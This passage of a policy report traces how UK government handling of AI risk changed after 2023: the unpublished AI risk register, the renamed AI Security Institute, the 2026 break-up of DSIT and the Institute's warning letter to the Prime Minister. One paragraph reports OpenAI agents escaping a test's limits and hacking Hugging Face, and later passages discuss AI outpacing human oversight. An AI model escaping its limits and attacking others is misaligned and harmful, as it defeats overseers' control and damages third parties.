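| National security assessment | Intelligence assessments informed the security annex; three security officials advised the Taskforce | Intelligence analysts probably helped to write the annex |
| Horizon scanning | Camrose assigned it to the Risk Function in November; GO-Science and the Royal Society did some before the summit | The Risk Function was probably too new to contribute much before the summit |

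## What happened to the division of work after 2023?

Ministers never announced that the Risk Function had closed or merged with another team, and in September 2026 official guidance still directed departments to it. But no version of its register has become public, and the Institute has set up its own team to analyse AI risks for the whole of government. By the end of November 2026, the Institute's directors were warning the Prime Minister directly.

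### The register stayed private

In early 2024, ministers wrote in a follow-up answer published by UK Parliament that the promised publication of the register would "commence from Spring 2024".

Labour won the general election in July 2024. In September, Feryal Clark, a minister in the new government, told MPs that officials were using the register. A peer then asked whether and when the government would introduce the register its predecessor had announced in February. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied on 18 December that the register had existed since 2023 and that maintaining it was one of the Risk Function's critical responsibilities. He did not mention publishing it, and said only that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public on our understanding of AI risks", which could mean anything from a consultation to a short summary.

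Vallance gave no reason for the delay. The obvious one is secrecy, since the register covers national security and a list of dangers the government has not dealt with would help an attacker. That could justify withholding some entries, but hardly all of them. The government already publishes a National Risk Register, an unclassified version of its internal assessment of possible national emergencies, and could have published a similar version of the AI register.

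The delay undermined the register's purpose as a common reference for regulators and outside groups. Officials may have shown it to regulators privately, but outside researchers cannot point out risks missing from a list they have never seen, and MPs cannot ask why a particular risk has no owner.

### The Institute drops "safety"

The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

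Kyle also gave the Institute new work. A criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, and he told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. Its remit still included loss of control, so "security" in the new name means more than defence against criminals and hostile states. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that models themselves could be dangerous, as well as the people misusing them.

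Ministers insisted that this was hardly a change. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on". That doesn't fit the founding paper, in which DSIT put "both AI safety and security" in scope and listed biased outputs among the first subjects for evaluation. It may still fairly describe how the researchers had spent their time.

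The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, accepted that every government has to deal with national security risks, but *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) reports that he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He feared that a wide range of harms would go unaddressed, including some that the government had promised to tackle through that institute, and he could not tell whether the government still had a plan for them.

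The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, interpreted the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* also warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities of their own. The institute's interpretation goes further than what Kyle announced. He described the partnership as a way to assess what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, which is a form of risk research.

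Birtwhistle's question about a plan was harder to answer. Kyle wrote that DSIT was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that systems are trustworthy). Both might help an employer who wants a fairer hiring tool, but as Kyle described them, ministers could not use either to find out whether anyone in government was responsible for the harm done by an unfair one.

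The Risk Function existed to do that, and its register covered risks to society, but Kyle mentioned neither the function nor the register in his letter or his statement. As the Institute's remit narrowed, the government needed the Risk Function more, to cover everything outside that remit.

### A second list of risks

Meanwhile, the Institute was taking on work similar to the Risk Function's. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute promised to continue horizon scanning to keep its research focused on the most critical risks. Camrose had assigned horizon scanning to the Risk Function in 2023, though to support the whole regulatory system rather than a single research programme.

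Two job advertisements from 2026 show how much further the Institute went. In one, *AI Risk Analysis Lead*, the AI Security Institute sought someone to build a risk assessment team with up to three analysts. The team would answer officials' queries about emerging risks and produce a new quarterly report tracking those risks, their impact and their likelihood. The successful applicant would design the report.

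The second advert, the AI Security Institute's *Head of AISI Insights*, was for a more senior official in charge of three teams:

- Situational Awareness, which reports quickly on new developments, including the use of AI to automate AI research
- Risk Analysis, which owns a "cross-HMG AI Risk Matrix" (HMG is His Majesty's Government)
- Assessment, which is building up the Institute's ability to combine intelligence with other kinds of evidence

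The Institute wanted the matrix to become "a cornerstone product for cross-Whitehall AI policy making". Applicants already had to hold developed vetting, the clearance for people who regularly handle top-secret material.

A risk matrix usually plots the likelihood of each risk against its impact. If this one does too, the government has had two central lists of AI risks that were meant for use across departments and recorded much the same information. Neither of the Institute's adverts mentioned the Risk Function or the register, so they left open whether the matrix had replaced the register, drew on it or duplicated part of it.

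There is some evidence that the Institute replaced the Risk Function. In February 2026 an MP asked DSIT how adequate it considered current risk modelling for frontier AI to be. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied on 5 March by describing the Institute's work, and he named no other body responsible for AI risk. But the question was about frontier systems, and a minister could have given the same answer in 2023 without implying anything about the Risk Function.

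The Institute's remit is a better reason to doubt that the matrix replaced the whole register. A security body with no focus on bias is unlikely to keep a full list of AI's risks to the economy and society. Its adverts also contain nothing about finding an owner for each risk or checking later what the owner has done. The analysts were to work closely with "DSIT policy teams", which could have included the Risk Function. The most likely arrangement is that the two lists overlapped on security risks and the Risk Function kept the rest, but no minister has confirmed this.

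### The government's AI risk toolkit

The latest official reference to the Risk Function is in the AI Risk Management Toolkit, which the Government Digital Service published on 8 September 2026 for civil servants who buy, build or run AI systems. A team using the toolkit first lists what could go wrong, then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact and multiplies the two scores. For example, a risk with a 50–80% probability (4) and a catastrophic impact (5) scores 20 out of 25. The team then decides whether to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to somebody better placed to manage it, or accept it.

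The Government Digital Service wants departments to share their logs with it and the Risk Function so that officials can see which risks to prioritise for "causal mapping". It says the Risk Function's staff prepare common risk scenarios and trace their causes, to help teams deal with causes instead of effects. This is more concrete than ministers' earlier descriptions of the staff's work.

But the scores would be hard to combine. Each team may weight its scores by its organisation's appetite for risk, so a 20 in one department might not mean the same as a 20 in another. The Risk Function would have to rescore the risks before ranking them for the whole government.

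The toolkit's publication date is also weaker evidence than it seems that the Risk Function was still at work. The toolkit places the team in DSIT, which the government had abolished seven weeks before publication, and calls the team the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team (CAIRF)". It also calls the government's Cyber Assessment Framework the "Cyber Assessment toolkit (CAF)". Somebody seems to have replaced "framework" with "toolkit" throughout an older draft, which may have been written well before DSIT was abolished.

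Old labels can also stay in place after a reorganisation, so they may not mean much. On 30 November 2026, the Institute's website still placed it in DSIT, in the footer of the page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### DSIT's abolition

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost at once. In a fact sheet published on 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government argued that technology and innovation are the foundation of all future industry and public services, not separate sectors, and so belong in the departments where they can have the most direct effect.

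Burnham instead moved much of the AI work to the centre of government. AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the Institute went to the Cabinet Office, whose core now forms part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government justified the move by saying that getting the civil service to use AI was urgent and that Burnham wanted a stronger, more strategic centre.

That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the 2023 Taskforce besides its name. The government described its job as driving overall AI strategy and unlocking opportunities for growth, prosperity and better public services, and did not mention risk. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who had answered for the unpublished register in December 2024.

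Onwurah warned that the break-up could fragment important policy areas and overload the departments receiving them. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Civil Service World) reported that she wrote to the three Secretaries of State concerned to ask for clarification. In September those ministers, Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, set out the new arrangement in a letter. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that a "small number of policy areas" had still not been assigned to a department and that some staff did not know where they would work.

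| AI and related work | Where it went |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, in the same office |
| AI adoption across the civil service | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Cyber security, online safety and the Government Digital Service | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
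| AI Economics Institute | Shared by the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury |
| Central AI Risk Function | No announced destination has come to light |

The Risk Function may have followed AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which would put it close to the Institute again. Or it may have been among the areas not assigned to a department. The Risk Function had begun as part of the plan for AI regulation, and in July the government did not say which department would take on regulation either.

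The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, considered the whole change a mistake. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that DSIT could consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. Narayan, by contrast, now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which ran the Government Digital Service. Dunlop added that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and that this one came just as DSIT had recovered from its own creation. She doubted that centralising AI would speed up its adoption, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to transform public services when it was in the Cabinet Office.

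Dunlop's argument is strongest for work that depends on many departments, such as the register, because officials looking for a risk owner now have to deal with new ministers, new remits and colleagues who have just moved. Her argument is weaker for the Institute, because she conceded that DSIT had at first struggled to influence the rest of government, and the Institute's evidence on frontier AI now has a much shorter route to the Prime Minister.

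Onwurah soon tested the new arrangement by asking Narayan about a real incident. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter dated 4 September, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety framework, what reporting requirements applied, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not ask about the register, although it was meant for this kind of case. The government had never given MPs a copy of it.

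### The Institute's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026 the Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks from AI. At Burnham's request, the AI Security Institute (2026) published it the next day, when he was due to appear before the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the Prime Minister on government policy.

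The letter is mainly about AI companies using AI to build their next models. De Zoete and Burnikell saw evidence that this was already speeding up development. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

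They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quoted their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only "once it is already under way". This is a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it also means the Institute might not be able to give much notice.

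Burnham read the central warning out to the committee and announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he would chair. He wanted countries to agree on four guardrails covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. He hoped to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. It also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

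In 2023, DSIT expected the Institute to feed its findings into government through functions such as the Risk Function. The Institute's directors later wrote to the Prime Minister, and he took their warning to Parliament within a day. Downing Street did not mention the Risk Function or the register in its account.

Burnham also assigned responsibilities himself. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He asked the department to arrange an expert-led review with lessons for the rest of government, and asked the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. This is similar to finding risk owners, but a Prime Minister can give orders, while the Risk Function had to persuade.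 He can do this for only a few risks at a time, and biased hiring software is unlikely to be one of them. The new cabinet committee could take on more of this work, but Downing Street did not say who would sit on it or which officials would keep track of the risks between meetings.

The shorter route still starts with access that the companies can withdraw. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited the Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but warned that its way of working was under threat because it still depended on the companies' goodwill. On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help with independent evaluation, but Downing Street announced no power to compel them.
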